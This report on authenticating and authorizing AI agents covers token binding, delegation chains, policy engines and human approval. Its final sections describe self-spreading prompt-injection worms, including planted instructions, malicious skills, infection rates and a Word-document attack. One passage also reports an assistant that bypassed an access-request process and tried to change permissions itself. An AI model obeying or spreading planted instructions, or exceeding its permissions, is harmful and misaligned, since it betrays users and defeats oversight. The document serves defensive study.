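### NIST's guidance on protecting tokens

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced IR 8587, its final guidelines on protecting tokens, written with CISA. They replace a December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. The final report recommends that tokens last no more than an hour, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. It also recommends that every token specify its audience and that organizations replace their signing keys on a schedule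 and keep tokens out of logs.

A service that receives a token should check the signing key, issuer, audience and validity period, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The audience check is easy to overlook, but without it, a dishonest warehouse that received the haulier's token for a stock query could use the same token at the payment service.

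The guidelines emphasize signing keys because someone who steals one can forge tokens for anybody. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack, cited by NIST, in which foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. On the invented network, a thief with the operator's signing key could pose as all 20,000 agents and make 1.2 million calls a minute without exceeding any agent's cap. The operator should keep this key in dedicated hardware that signs tokens but never releases the key.

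NIST wrote the guidelines for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and following them is voluntary. They mainly cover tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one, so they largely exclude ordinary API keys. Mascellino notes that they apply to agents' signed tokens but do not address the wider risks of agents. An operator that follows all the guidelines will have well-protected tokens, but most of these may still be bearer tokens.

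### DPoP

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token useless by itself. The haulier's agent creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token.

On every call, the agent sends the token and a new signed proof. The proof contains the public key, the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this request. A thief who finds only the token in a log can't produce a valid proof, so the service refuses the call.

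A thief who also copies a proof can reuse it only for the same type of request to the same address. The service can block even that by storing each proof's unique number and rejecting repeats. If each proof is valid for one minute, the service needs to store about 7,000 numbers at the invented network's average traffic.

DPoP does not protect against someone who copies the private key along with the token, which is easy if the agent keeps both in the same file. The proof also does not cover the content of the message. TLS protects the content in transit, but a dishonest relay that decrypts the traffic could hold back the original message and send different text with the original's proof. Agents that send payment instructions through relays should therefore sign the instructions too.

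### Mutual TLS and the lost caller

In mutual TLS, the agent proves its identity when it opens a connection. It sends its certificate and signs a record of the messages that set up the connection, which include new random values from both sides. The server checks the signature, the certificate's dates and whether it trusts the issuer. An eavesdropper can't reuse the signature, because the next connection will have different random values. This one check covers every call on the connection, whereas DPoP needs a new signature for each call. But somebody has to issue and renew certificates for all 20,000 agents.

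Mutual TLS identifies only the machine or program at the other end of one connection. When the haulier's agent cancels a booking and asks for a refund, it connects to the gateway, which checks the agent's certificate. The gateway then opens its own connection to the booking service, using its own certificate, and the booking service does the same to reach the payment service. Each connection is authenticated, but the payment service receives only the booking service's certificate, which doesn't show whether the request began with the haulier's agent, another agent or a fault in the booking service. The gateway can't pass on the agent's proof of identity, because the agent's signature covers only the setup of its own connection to the gateway.

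The simplest repair is for the gateway to add a line naming the agent whose certificate it checked. This works if the gateway deletes any such line that arrives from outside and the other services accept the line only from the gateway. But a compromised service further along could still change the name.

It is safer to send the agent's identity in a signed token and keep mutual TLS for each connection. The services shouldn't forward the agent's original token, since each one could misuse it elsewhere. Instead, the booking service can use OAuth token exchange. It sends the agent's token to the authorization server and proves its own identity, and the server returns a new token valid only at the payment service. The new token names the haulier's agent as the source of the request and the booking service as the party now acting on it, so the payment service can check and log both. NIST also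 mentions Transaction Tokens, a newer specification for carrying such information through a chain of calls.

The same gap exists in MCP. After an agent authenticates to an MCP server, the server often has to log in to another service to do the work. South reports that MCP had not fully standardized this second step, so developers often wrote their own solutions. An operator should list a tool server only if its provider explains how the server passes on the agent's identity.

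### Workload identity with SPIFFE

DPoP and mutual TLS both require that the agent already has a private key and that the operator knows whose it is. In many companies, someone sets this up by pasting a secret into a file, which a thief can copy. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, removes that step.

Under SPIFFE, each running program, or workload, has a name such as `spiffe://haulier.example/agents/freight`. The haulier lists which program may use which name. When the freight agent starts, it requests a credential from a helper program on the same machine without sending a secret. The helper uses the operating system to identify the process that made the request and get details such as its user account and software package. If these details match the haulier's list, the agent receives a short-lived certificate or signed token containing its name. It can use the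 certificate for mutual TLS and get a new one automatically before the old one expires. SPIRE is the best-known software for running SPIFFE.

An agent's name doesn't prove its identity, since any program can write that name in a message. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on authenticating agents, therefore requires each agent to hold a credential that is cryptographically bound to its identifier. The draft accepts SPIFFE names and other identifiers based on WIMSE, a related effort to identify workloads across several systems.

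Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but point out that they authenticate "the container and not the content". The operator learns that an approved process sent the request but not what the process will do next.

On an open network, SPIFFE also requires the operator to trust the haulier's account of what is running, because the haulier runs the system that checks its own programs. A dishonest haulier could assign the freight agent's name to any program. SPIFFE is therefore most useful inside one company, or when the operator hosts the agents on its own machines. An owner with one agent on a laptop would gain little for the effort of running SPIFFE.

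### Signed web requests

Agents also visit websites where they have no account. These sites have usually identified automated visitors by their user-agent string, which any program can copy, or by their internet address, which may change. Web Bot Auth replaces both identifiers with a signature.

As in the Agent Network Protocol, the company that runs the agent publishes its public keys on its website so that others can check its signatures. The agent signs parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting, and adds the signature, an expiry time and the location of the keys. Because the signature is attached to the request, it remains valid when the request passes through several services, provided none of them changes a signed part.

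Web Bot Auth comes last because it works between parties with no prior relationship, but it isn't stronger than mutual TLS in every respect. If the signature doesn't cover the body of a request, an intermediary can change the body. Unless the site checks for repeats, someone who copies a signed request can send it again before the signature expires. A company that runs a browsing agent for a million customers may also sign all their requests with the same key, in which case the site learns which company is responsible but can't tell one customer's agent from another's.

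Signing is also voluntary, so a site can't assume that an unsigned visitor is human. Web Bot Auth would not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because Perplexity chose not to identify its assistant.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Status | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | No standard for sharing with agents | None |
| API key | Each operator designs its own | Reading public data under a low cap |
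| OAuth 2.0 token | IETF standard since 2012; version 2.1 began as a draft in 2020 | Low-risk calls by agents that can't sign |
| DPoP | IETF standard since 2023 | Most agents on an open network |
| Mutual TLS | Part of the TLS standard; IETF standard for binding OAuth tokens to certificates since 2020 | Companies that can manage certificates |
| SPIFFE | Open specification in production use; NIST still called WIMSE emerging in August 2026 | Agents on machines that one organization controls |
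| Web Bot Auth | IETF drafts since 2025, based on a 2024 standard for signed web requests | Agents visiting sites without an account |

As a rule, an operator should use bearer credentials only where it could tolerate everything a thief might do with them before they expire. On the invented network, a thief who made 600 timetable lookups would do no harm, but one who made 600 payments might ruin an agent's owner. Agents that can post messages or spend money should therefore have to prove that they hold a key.

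For most of the 2,000 owners, DPoP with ten-minute tokens is probably the best choice, because an agent can create its own key pair and the operator doesn't have to issue certificates. Larger companies could use mutual TLS instead. The operator should provide free software that handles the signing, since owners who find signing difficult may ask for an API key. Once an agent has registered a key, the network should refuse any token for that agent that isn't bound to a key, because a thief could use an unbound token without having the agent's key.

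### What a valid credential leaves unproved

A hijacked agent passes even the strongest of these checks. If a planted instruction tells the haulier's agent to send its price list to a competitor, the agent signs that request as correctly as any other.

The signature also doesn't show which model chose the action or what instructions it had, because the haulier can change both and keep the same key. The haulier could also have lent the key to another company, since proof of possession shows only that the sender can use the key. Biometric Update reports a similar concern from Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of iProov, about agents that present a valid passkey when nobody has verified their specific intent. iProov sells identity checks, but every method in the table has the gap he describes.

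### Attestation of the running software

Hardware-backed attestation can answer part of the question about what is running. It relies on a processor that can run a program in a protected area, where the rest of the computer can't read or change it. The manufacturer has given the processor a secret signing key. To attest the haulier's agent, the operator and the agent would follow these steps:

1. The operator sends the agent a random number.
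2. The agent's program creates a key pair inside the protected area.
3. The processor computes a hash of the software it loaded there, and signs a report containing the hash, the random number and the new public key.
4. The operator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
5. If they match, the operator issues a credential that works only with the new key.

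The operator now has evidence from the hardware, not just the haulier, that approved software holds the key. If the software is written to keep the key inside the protected area, the haulier can't lend a copy to anyone. Attestation also helps the operator tell copies of an agent apart. Otsuka and colleagues observe that without a link to hardware, nobody can enforce a limit of one instance per agent. With attestation, the operator can limit an agent to one machine, though an owner can still buy more machines and register more agents.

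The evidence covers only what the processor measured. If the haulier's program sends its questions to a model hosted by another company, the evidence does not cover the model, and the hosting company would have to attest its own machines. Even when the measurement includes the model and its standing instructions, a matching hash shows that they are the approved versions, not that they are safe. If each of the 20,000 agents had its own software and received one small fix a week, the operator would also have to approve 20,000 new hashes a week.

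Attestation can't detect that an agent has been hijacked by text it reads. The processor measures the program when it loads, but the planted instruction arrives later as ordinary input, so the program and model remain as approved even while the agent sends out its price list.

The owner also has physical access to the machine, unless it is in someone else's data center. Researchers with such access have extracted secrets from protected areas made by several companies, so a determined owner might be able to forge a report. NIST says many people expect cloud services to offer agents better security, partly because these services can use hardware as a basis for trust. But it also expects agents to keep running on people's own computers.

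Full attestation is therefore worth considering for agents that handle large payments and run stable software in a data center. For other agents, the operator could require only that the private key stay in a security chip, which many laptops and phones already have. The owner could still change the software, and a thief who copied the agent's files would not get the key. A thief who controlled the computer could use the chip to sign requests until the owner shut them out.

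## Granting and delegating permissions

A valid signature shows that the haulier's agent sent a request, but the network still has to check whether the agent is allowed to make it. Least privilege means granting only what a job requires, which is easy when the job is narrow. Vinay Thakker told Help Net Security that an agent sorting support tickets needs only to read the queue and change routing and labels.

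Many jobs on a shared network are harder to predict. To get a shipment through customs, the retailer's agent may need an invoice, a certificate of origin or a message to the factory, and nobody knows which until customs asks. South points out that approving everything a flexible agent might need conflicts with least privilege, since the agent then holds many permissions it will never use.

An agent can also exceed its job without any attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself. It is therefore safer to start an agent with few permissions and let it request more as the task develops, provided that something other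 than the agent decides whether to grant them.

### Permissions by role, attribute and task

Suppose the haulier's agent sends a request to cancel booking 4471. The operator could have given the agent the role of "carrier" and allowed carriers to cancel bookings. Twenty roles might cover all 20,000 agents on the invented network, so staff could read the whole list of roles in an afternoon. But this rule applies no matter whose booking it is, so the haulier's agent could also cancel a competitor's. NIST says that broad role-based permissions remain a problem even in modern systems, partly because accounts accumulate permissions over time.

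A rule based on attributes compares facts about the agent, the booking and the circumstances. For example, an agent may cancel a booking if the agent's owner is the carrier and the lorry hasn't left. This rule covers every future booking and excludes competitors' bookings. It still lets a hijacked agent cancel all of its owner's bookings before the lorries leave, and it fails if the network's records list the wrong carrier.

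A task-based permission covers one job, such as canceling booking 4471 before noon on Thursday. This type comes closest to least privilege, because someone who hijacked the agent could cancel only that booking. But if each agent's 500 daily calls belonged to 25 tasks, the operator would have to issue 500,000 permissions a day. Software would have to create nearly all of them, for instance from customers' orders.

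Operators can combine these methods. A role can set the outer limit on what an agent may do, attributes can exclude other owners' property, and actions that cost money or are hard to undo can require a task permission.

### A decision outside the model

The program that applies these rules should be separate from the agent's model. When the haulier's agent sends its cancellation, the gateway holds the request and passes three facts to a policy engine: the agent is agent-08817, the action is "cancel", and the booking is 4471. The engine then checks four conditions:

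1. The agent's registration is active, and its role is "carrier".
2. The booking lists the haulier as the carrier.
3. An unexpired task permission names this agent, this booking and this action.
4. The cancellation fee is no more than $50.

If the fee is $35 and the other conditions hold, the engine returns "allow" and the gateway carries out the request. If the agent tries to cancel booking 4472 without a task permission, the engine returns "deny", however often the agent repeats the request. The agent may add that the customer is desperate, but the engine never reads that text, whereas a language model in the engine's place might allow the cancellation because of it.

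The engine should take the carrier and the fee from the network's records, because the agent could misstate them. If it can't reach those records, it should refuse the request. The refusal should name the missing permission so that an honest agent can ask for it instead of looking for a workaround.

NIST also mentions AuthZEN, a specification that standardizes how a service asks an outside policy engine whether to allow a request. An operator that uses it can change engines without rewriting every service on the network.

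A fixed policy can't determine whether canceling booking 4471 is a good idea. If the four conditions hold, the engine will allow the cancellation even if the agent has misread the customer's message.

### From a person to agent A to agent B

Permissions become harder to track when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the retailer's shipping manager tells the retailer's agent (agent A) to get shipment 912 through customs and spend up to $100. Agent A hands the filing to the customs broker's agent (agent B). If agent A shared its token with agent B, agent B could do everything agent A can, and the log would record agent B's actions as agent A's.

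OAuth traditionally describes permissions with short labels called scopes, such as "customs", which don't specify a shipment or an amount. Rich Authorization Requests replace the label with structured details. Agent A's request might contain:

`{"type": "customs", "shipment": "912", "actions": ["read", "file", "pay"], "limit": "100 USD"}`

The authorization server shows these details to the manager. After she approves them, it records her grant and issues token 1 to agent A.

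To involve agent B, agent A uses token exchange, the same procedure that lets a booking service call a payment service for an agent. Agent A sends token 1 to the authorization server and asks for token 2, a narrower token that only agent B will accept. Agent B can't use token 2 at the filing service, so it has to send it back to the authorization server and prove its own identity to get token 3.

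When agent B files the declaration, the gateway checks token 3 and replaces it with a Transaction Token. The filing service passes this token to the payment service, which can then see who requested the payment and why.

| Token | Principal | Acting agent | Accepted by | Permissions for shipment 912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | A | Filing service | Read, file, pay up to $100 |
| 2 | Manager | A | Agent B | Read, file, pay up to $40 |
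| 3 | Manager | B, with A listed as the earlier agent | Filing service | Read, file, pay up to $40 |
| Transaction Token | Manager | B | The operator's internal services | Pay the $35 filing fee |

Otsuka and colleagues explain that such tokens identify the person and the agent in separate fields, usually called "sub" (subject) and "act" (actor). A service can therefore distinguish the manager's own requests from those an agent makes for her.

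Under the token exchange standard, a service bases access decisions on the principal, the current agent and the permissions in the token. It treats earlier agents in the chain as information only. The filing service therefore won't detect that agent A passed on more permissions than it had. The authorization server has to catch this when it issues token 2, and the standard leaves the rules for this to the server's operator.

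Checking a chain of delegation is manageable on a network with one authorization server because that server issued every token. Transaction Tokens likewise work among services that trust one issuer. If agent B belonged to another network, that network's services could not reliably check the chain. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a permission back to the person who gave it.

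### The intersection rule

Agent B may take an action under this chain only if every link permits it, and the lowest spending limit applies.

| Link | Read invoice | File declaration | Pay | Cancel shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own permissions | Yes | Yes | $500 | Yes |
| Her grant to agent A | Yes | Yes | $100 | No |
| Agent A's own permissions | Yes | Yes | $300 | Yes |
| Agent A's grant to agent B | Yes | Yes | $40 | No |
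| Agent B's own permissions | Yes | Yes | $1,000 | No |
| **Result** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **$40** | **No** |

Agent B may spend $1,000 in its other work, but that permission doesn't apply to this task. The manager also can't use agent B to do anything she isn't allowed to do herself. Thakker recommends the same rule for agents that do tasks for one person, with both the agent and the person named in the log. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* also limits such agents to the user's permissions. It treats agents that start work on a schedule or an alarm as a separate case, since no user is making a request. For these agents, the operator could treat the agent's owner as the principal.

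The rule requires the server to compare permissions, which is difficult when organizations describe them differently. The retailer may think "file" includes correcting a declaration later, while the broker may treat corrections as a separate permission. Otsuka and colleagues list the lack of a shared vocabulary and the lack of a widely used token format that records the whole chain as the two main obstacles to enforcing the rule in practice. An operator can solve the vocabulary problem on its own network by publishing a list of actions and refusing any request that uses other terms.

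An agent that serves a team must also account for the permissions of everyone who will see its reply. South found no widely used protocol for this. Suppose ten people share a channel with an agent, and only nine of them may see a price list. If one of the nine asks for the list, that person's permission is enough for a private reply. But all ten would see a reply in the channel, so there the agent must be limited to the permissions they all share.

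### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a way to give an agent authority without giving it the user's identity. It extends OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

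A service that receives all three can confirm who gave the authority, which agent has it, and whether the request falls within it. In the earlier example, the services relied on the authorization server's record that the manager had agreed. A delegation token she had signed would give them direct evidence of her agreement, which would be more useful in a dispute between companies that don't trust each other's servers.

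The paper also proposes turning permissions that people write in ordinary language into fixed access rules. This would let a manager who can't write a policy write "don't spend much on storage" instead. If a language model translates her instruction, it may set the limit at $500 when she meant $50, so the rule should need her approval before it takes effect. The policy engine can then apply it without using a language model.

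The proposal doesn't settle what happens after several delegations. South's later work for the OpenID Foundation still lists agents that create sub-agents as an open risk, because there is no clear way to narrow permissions at each step of the resulting chain.

### Why spending needs a shared count

Agents can exceed a budget even when every delegation correctly narrows permissions. Suppose the manager allows agent A to spend $100, and agent A gives ten sub-agents a limit of $20 each. Each sub-agent has a lower limit than agent A, so every token satisfies the intersection rule, but together the ten can spend $200.

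Agent A could instead give each sub-agent $10. Their total spending would then stay within the limit, but a sub-agent that needed $15 would have to stop even if the other nine had spent nothing.

A better solution is for the payment service to keep one running total of spending under the manager's grant. Every token derived from the grant carries the grant's number, including tokens for sub-agents of sub-agents. If the ten sub-agents each request $20, the first five payments bring the total to $100, and the service refuses the sixth.

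The service has to check the count and update it in a single step. Otherwise, if the count is at $90 and two requests for $10 arrive together, the service may check both against $90 and approve them, for a total of $110. When the final price is uncertain, the service can reserve money first. For example, it might reserve $20, pay $14 and release the remaining $6. Reservations should also expire, or a sub-agent that crashes could tie up part of the budget indefinitely.

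When several payment services share a budget, the operator can have them all check the same running total, but then every payment stops if that total is unavailable. The operator can instead divide the budget, perhaps $60 for one service and $40 for another, and accept that some money may go unused.

Limits on API calls have the same weakness. With a cap of 60 calls a minute per agent, an average owner with ten agents can make 600. Adding a cap of 120 a minute per owner would still allow about 35 times the average owner's normal traffic, but attackers would need 58 owners instead of 12 to match the network's usual load. However, a haulage company with 300 agents would average 104 calls a minute and exceed 120 in busy hours, so the operator would have to raise the cap for large owners on request.

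If the operator's count resets every minute, an agent limited to 60 calls a minute can make 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The operator can prevent this with an allowance that refills by one call a second and never holds more than ten. An agent could then make ten calls at once, but no more than 70 in any 60 seconds.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the file.

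An agent with many clients can make the same mistake. Suppose agent B handles customs for 200 companies and can read all their invoices. One client, a competitor of the retailer, asks it to attach the invoice for shipment 912 "for comparison". Authentication doesn't help, because the competitor and agent B are both who they claim to be. If agent B requests the invoice with its own broad credential, the document service will return it.

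Delegation tokens prevent this if agent B has to present one that derives from the requester. The competitor has no permission to read shipment 912's invoice, so the intersection of its permissions and agent B's doesn't include that invoice. The policy engine refuses the request even if the competitor gets agent B's model to make it.

This only works if agent B's model can't choose among its clients' tokens. Agent B also holds a token from the retailer, and a cleverly worded message might cause the model to use that one. Ordinary code around the model should therefore select the token based on which client sent the request. This combines the controls NIST recommends. Delegation ties the token to the client, least privilege removes agent B's broad credential, and a fixed policy outside the model applies the same rule every time.

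Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to an agent's requests becomes a confused deputy if it adds them to any request the agent makes. He recommends that the proxy give each agent its own permissions and send requests only to approved destinations. The list of destinations also helps when an attacker hides an instruction in shipment 912's own paperwork. The retailer's token allows agent B to read that shipment's invoice, but the agent couldn't send it to an address that isn't on the list.

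MCP servers can be confused deputies too. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent logged in to an MCP server can use every tool the server offers, and that the tools may act with the server's own authority. A tool call also doesn't refer to the consent behind it. An operator that lists MCP servers should have its gateway check each tool call separately and attach the number of the relevant grant.

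These controls govern requests, but not information already in the model's memory. If agent B has read the retailer's invoice for a legitimate task, it could later repeat the prices to the competitor without making a new request to the document service. Agent B's owner should therefore keep a separate memory for each client.

### Proving that a request satisfies a policy

The policy engine has to see the facts it checks, and an owner may not want to reveal them. For example, a network might let only carriers with at least $1 million of insurance accept valuable cargo, but a carrier may prefer to keep its exact cover secret. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the agent prove that its request satisfies the policy without showing the private facts.

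In their prototype, the agent combines its secret key, its private facts and its plan to produce a proof. The gateway receives the proof with four public values: the agent's identifier, a hash of the plan, a number for one-time use and a time. A valid proof shows three things:

- The agent knows the secret behind the identifier.
- The plan matches the hash.
- The private facts and the plan satisfy the policy.

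As with DPoP, the gateway rejects a reused number or an outdated proof. If someone copies the proof and attaches it to a different plan, the hash won't match and the check fails.

The researchers ran one small policy 20 times on a desktop computer. On average, preparing the inputs took about 62 milliseconds, creating the proof took 352 and checking it took 309. The proof was 805 bytes. These times include starting the software for each run, so a service that kept it running would probably be faster.

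At the measured speed, requiring a separate proof for every call would add nearly 22 seconds to a task with 30 calls in a row. The hypothetical network would have to run about 36 checks at once to keep up with average traffic. One proof for the whole plan would add less than a second, but somebody would then have to confirm that the agent followed the plan.

The prototype doesn't do this. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a proof about a request doesn't show what the agent does afterwards, and leave that problem open. Circumstances can also change between the check and the action, for example if the haulier's insurance lapses an hour later. Their model can tie a proof to the circumstances in which the agent made the request, but the prototype doesn't include this.

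Nobody has independently audited the prototype, and the researchers haven't tested it on a chain of agents. They note that a chain would need an additional proof that each step only narrowed the permissions. Users have to trust the proof system's setup procedure, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the proof system. Changing the policy also requires rebuilding the program that creates the proofs.

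For an operator, the biggest problem may be where the private facts come from. The model's basic conditions don't require an insurer or anyone else to have signed those facts. Unless the policy adds that requirement, the haulier's agent could invent $1 million of insurance and still produce a valid proof.

The experiment shows that such proofs are feasible for a small, fixed policy. Most operators don't need them yet, because they already hold the facts their policies use, and an ordinary policy engine can check those facts in milliseconds. The proofs would be more useful between competing companies that must show they meet a condition but have good reason not to share the details.

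### Approving each action, or setting limits in advance

An operator could also require a person to approve every action. On the invented network, an average owner's ten agents make 5,000 calls a day. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take almost 14 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take about eight minutes.

Approval requests take time, and NIST warns that too many of them can cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until they approve one. Careless approvals may be worse than none, because the log will record that a person accepted responsibility for something they never considered.

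Officials disagree about how closely people should oversee AI agents. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports on a discussion in Washington in October 2026. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies, after staff cutbacks, could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back. His approach is more realistic for routine calls, but it makes sense to keep a human in the loop for the few that could do serious damage.

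NIST mentions a middle course. AI developers are working on approved "flight plans" for agents' actions, which could keep sensitive information out of prompts and reduce consent fatigue. For shipment 912, the manager might approve this plan once:

1. Read the invoice and the certificate of origin.
2. Send both to agent B.
3. Let agent B file one declaration and pay up to $40.
4. Stop and ask if customs requests anything else.

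The gateway would compare each call with the plan and allow those that fit. If customs asked for a factory inspection report, agent A would have to request an addition, so the manager would see one unusual request instead of dozens of routine ones. However, the agent has to predict what it will need, and it will request many additions if the plan is too narrow or hold permissions it may never need if the plan is too broad.

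If an agent can press its own "approve" button, a recorded approval isn't evidence that a person agreed. Biometric Update suggests that riskier approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical passkey or a face scan that checks for a live person. The record should show exactly what the person saw, and the approval should cover only that action. In the article's example, an employee approves one request for viewing access to one dashboard, and a different dashboard would need a new approval.

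According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of iProov makes a similar case for the company's new open-source approval software, which can use a live face scan as evidence. The scan shows that a person was present, but not that they read the request.

The person also needs an accurate description of what they are approving. An agent that writes its own description may call a $4,000 payment "the usual fee", so the authorization server should generate the text from the request's structured details, including the amount and the recipient. If the person isn't logged in, the server can send the text to their phone using a standard called CIBA. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this kind of approval can keep pace with autonomous agents, which is another reason to reserve it for a few important actions.

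The operator of the invented network could reasonably start by letting agents read and post within fixed limits, requiring a plan for tasks that involve other companies' agents, and asking a person about payments over $50 or actions nobody can undo. The operator should apply the $50 threshold to the grant's shared count, because otherwise an agent could avoid it by making ten payments of $49.

The operator should also look at how people respond to approval requests. Someone who approves 50 a day and never refuses one may have a very good agent or may not be reading them. With the owner's consent, the operator could occasionally include a harmless test request that should be refused, such as a payment to a company that doesn't exist. If the person approves it, the owner should reduce the number of requests or give the job to someone else.

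## Containing harmful instructions passed between agents

Suppose the haulier's agent reads a freight offer containing a planted instruction to save a stranger's web address and repeat the whole offer to every agent it deals with. If the agent obeys, it sends correctly signed messages that its permissions allow, so the gateway delivers them. Some recipients may also obey and pass the offer on. The policy engine that protects a confused deputy doesn't stop this, because sending an offer is an ordinary action.

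### Direct messages, public posts and shared memory

A direct message usually has one reader, but the sender can answer that reader's objections and try again. In *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an infected agent (one that has adopted a harmful text and passes it on) could make up to three attempts on each target. Agents running DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%.

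A public post reaches many agents at once, but each may trust it less. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that agents were much less likely to adopt a spreading text if their prompt said they were on a social network.

An entry in shared memory outlasts the conversation that produced it, and agents that read it later may not know who wrote it. Agents on Moltbook faced the same danger while outsiders could rewrite its posts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems run by language models, although security engineers usually worry most about who can change a file. An agent that only reads a note may still follow malicious instructions in it.

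Ordinary documents can work as shared memory too. Security researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in tiny white text in a Word document. When someone used the document as a source, Microsoft's Copilot assistant followed the instructions and copied them into the new document, so that document could spread them further. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Microsoft confirmed the behavior on 31 March but failed twice to fix it. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with no fix in place.

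### The first experiments

Researchers demonstrated self-spreading prompts in 2024. One, Morris II, attacked email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them later. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the storage software did the copying in attacks of this kind, so nobody had to persuade an agent to spread anything. *Prompt Infection* (2024) had agents pass instructions directly to one another, and found that self-copying instructions worked better than ordinary ones in most scenarios. These studies showed that the attack was possible, but they used older models in simple setups, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

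### Tests on newer models

Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent began with a belief and an urge to spread it, and could only send direct messages. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the spreading text over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted a teammate as infected only if its final notes clearly argued for the belief.

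A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread more widely. When the first agent to hold a belief could reach only one teammate, the belief rarely spread any further.

Their second experiment resembled a large network where agents meet briefly. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then the researchers erased the conversation and left only the files. The spreading text contained an instruction, which ranged from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The first agent infected 61% of its partners. Later agents infected 55% of theirs if they had saved the text in the file that loads whenever they start, but only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere, mostly because those agents didn't try to pass it on.

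Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text and warned its partner instead. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so operators can't assume a more capable model is safer.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents. A trial succeeded only if the target agent saved the harmful instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The most effective route was a malicious "skill", an add-on from a public marketplace, which succeeded in 82% of the trials that used it.

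They also let infections spread from agent to agent for up to five steps. Plain text lasted 3.0 steps on average because agents weakened it by rewording it, while skills lasted 4.8 because agents passed them on as unchanged files. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, the text was still in every agent's files after five restarts.

These rates are probably higher than they would be on an open network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels carry other messages, which distract agents, and that people may notice a strange request. None of the five models they tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but four were among the ten most used with OpenClaw, so they represent agents that an open network would have to admit.

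*AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same weakness in its own models in June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model that invents prompt injections. In the simplest case, a hidden instruction in an email led an assistant running GPT-5.4-mini to quote the entire email in its reply, including the instruction. Other instructions spread through files and, with GPT-5.5, through Slack. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. The email case is still worrying because people often quote emails in replies, so the copying would not look suspicious.

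### Tests on real networks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes Microsoft's attacks on a working network of agents. According to copilot-autogent's blog post about the test, *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, more than 100 agents ran continuously on the company's internal platform, each for a different person. They used forums, direct messages and a marketplace. Microsoft says that single malicious messages spread between agents and that even GPT-5 struggled, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been nearly immune to prompt injection in an earlier simulated marketplace. The models and settings differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the network itself.

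Moltbook offers a much larger natural experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 for attempts to start a self-spreading message. After removing one spam campaign, they found about 2,000 such posts by roughly 400 authors. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts with synchronized timing wrote most of the posts. A few other agents obeyed and reposted the message, but activity faded once the seven stopped. The researchers concluded that probably no message had spread successfully from agent to agent.

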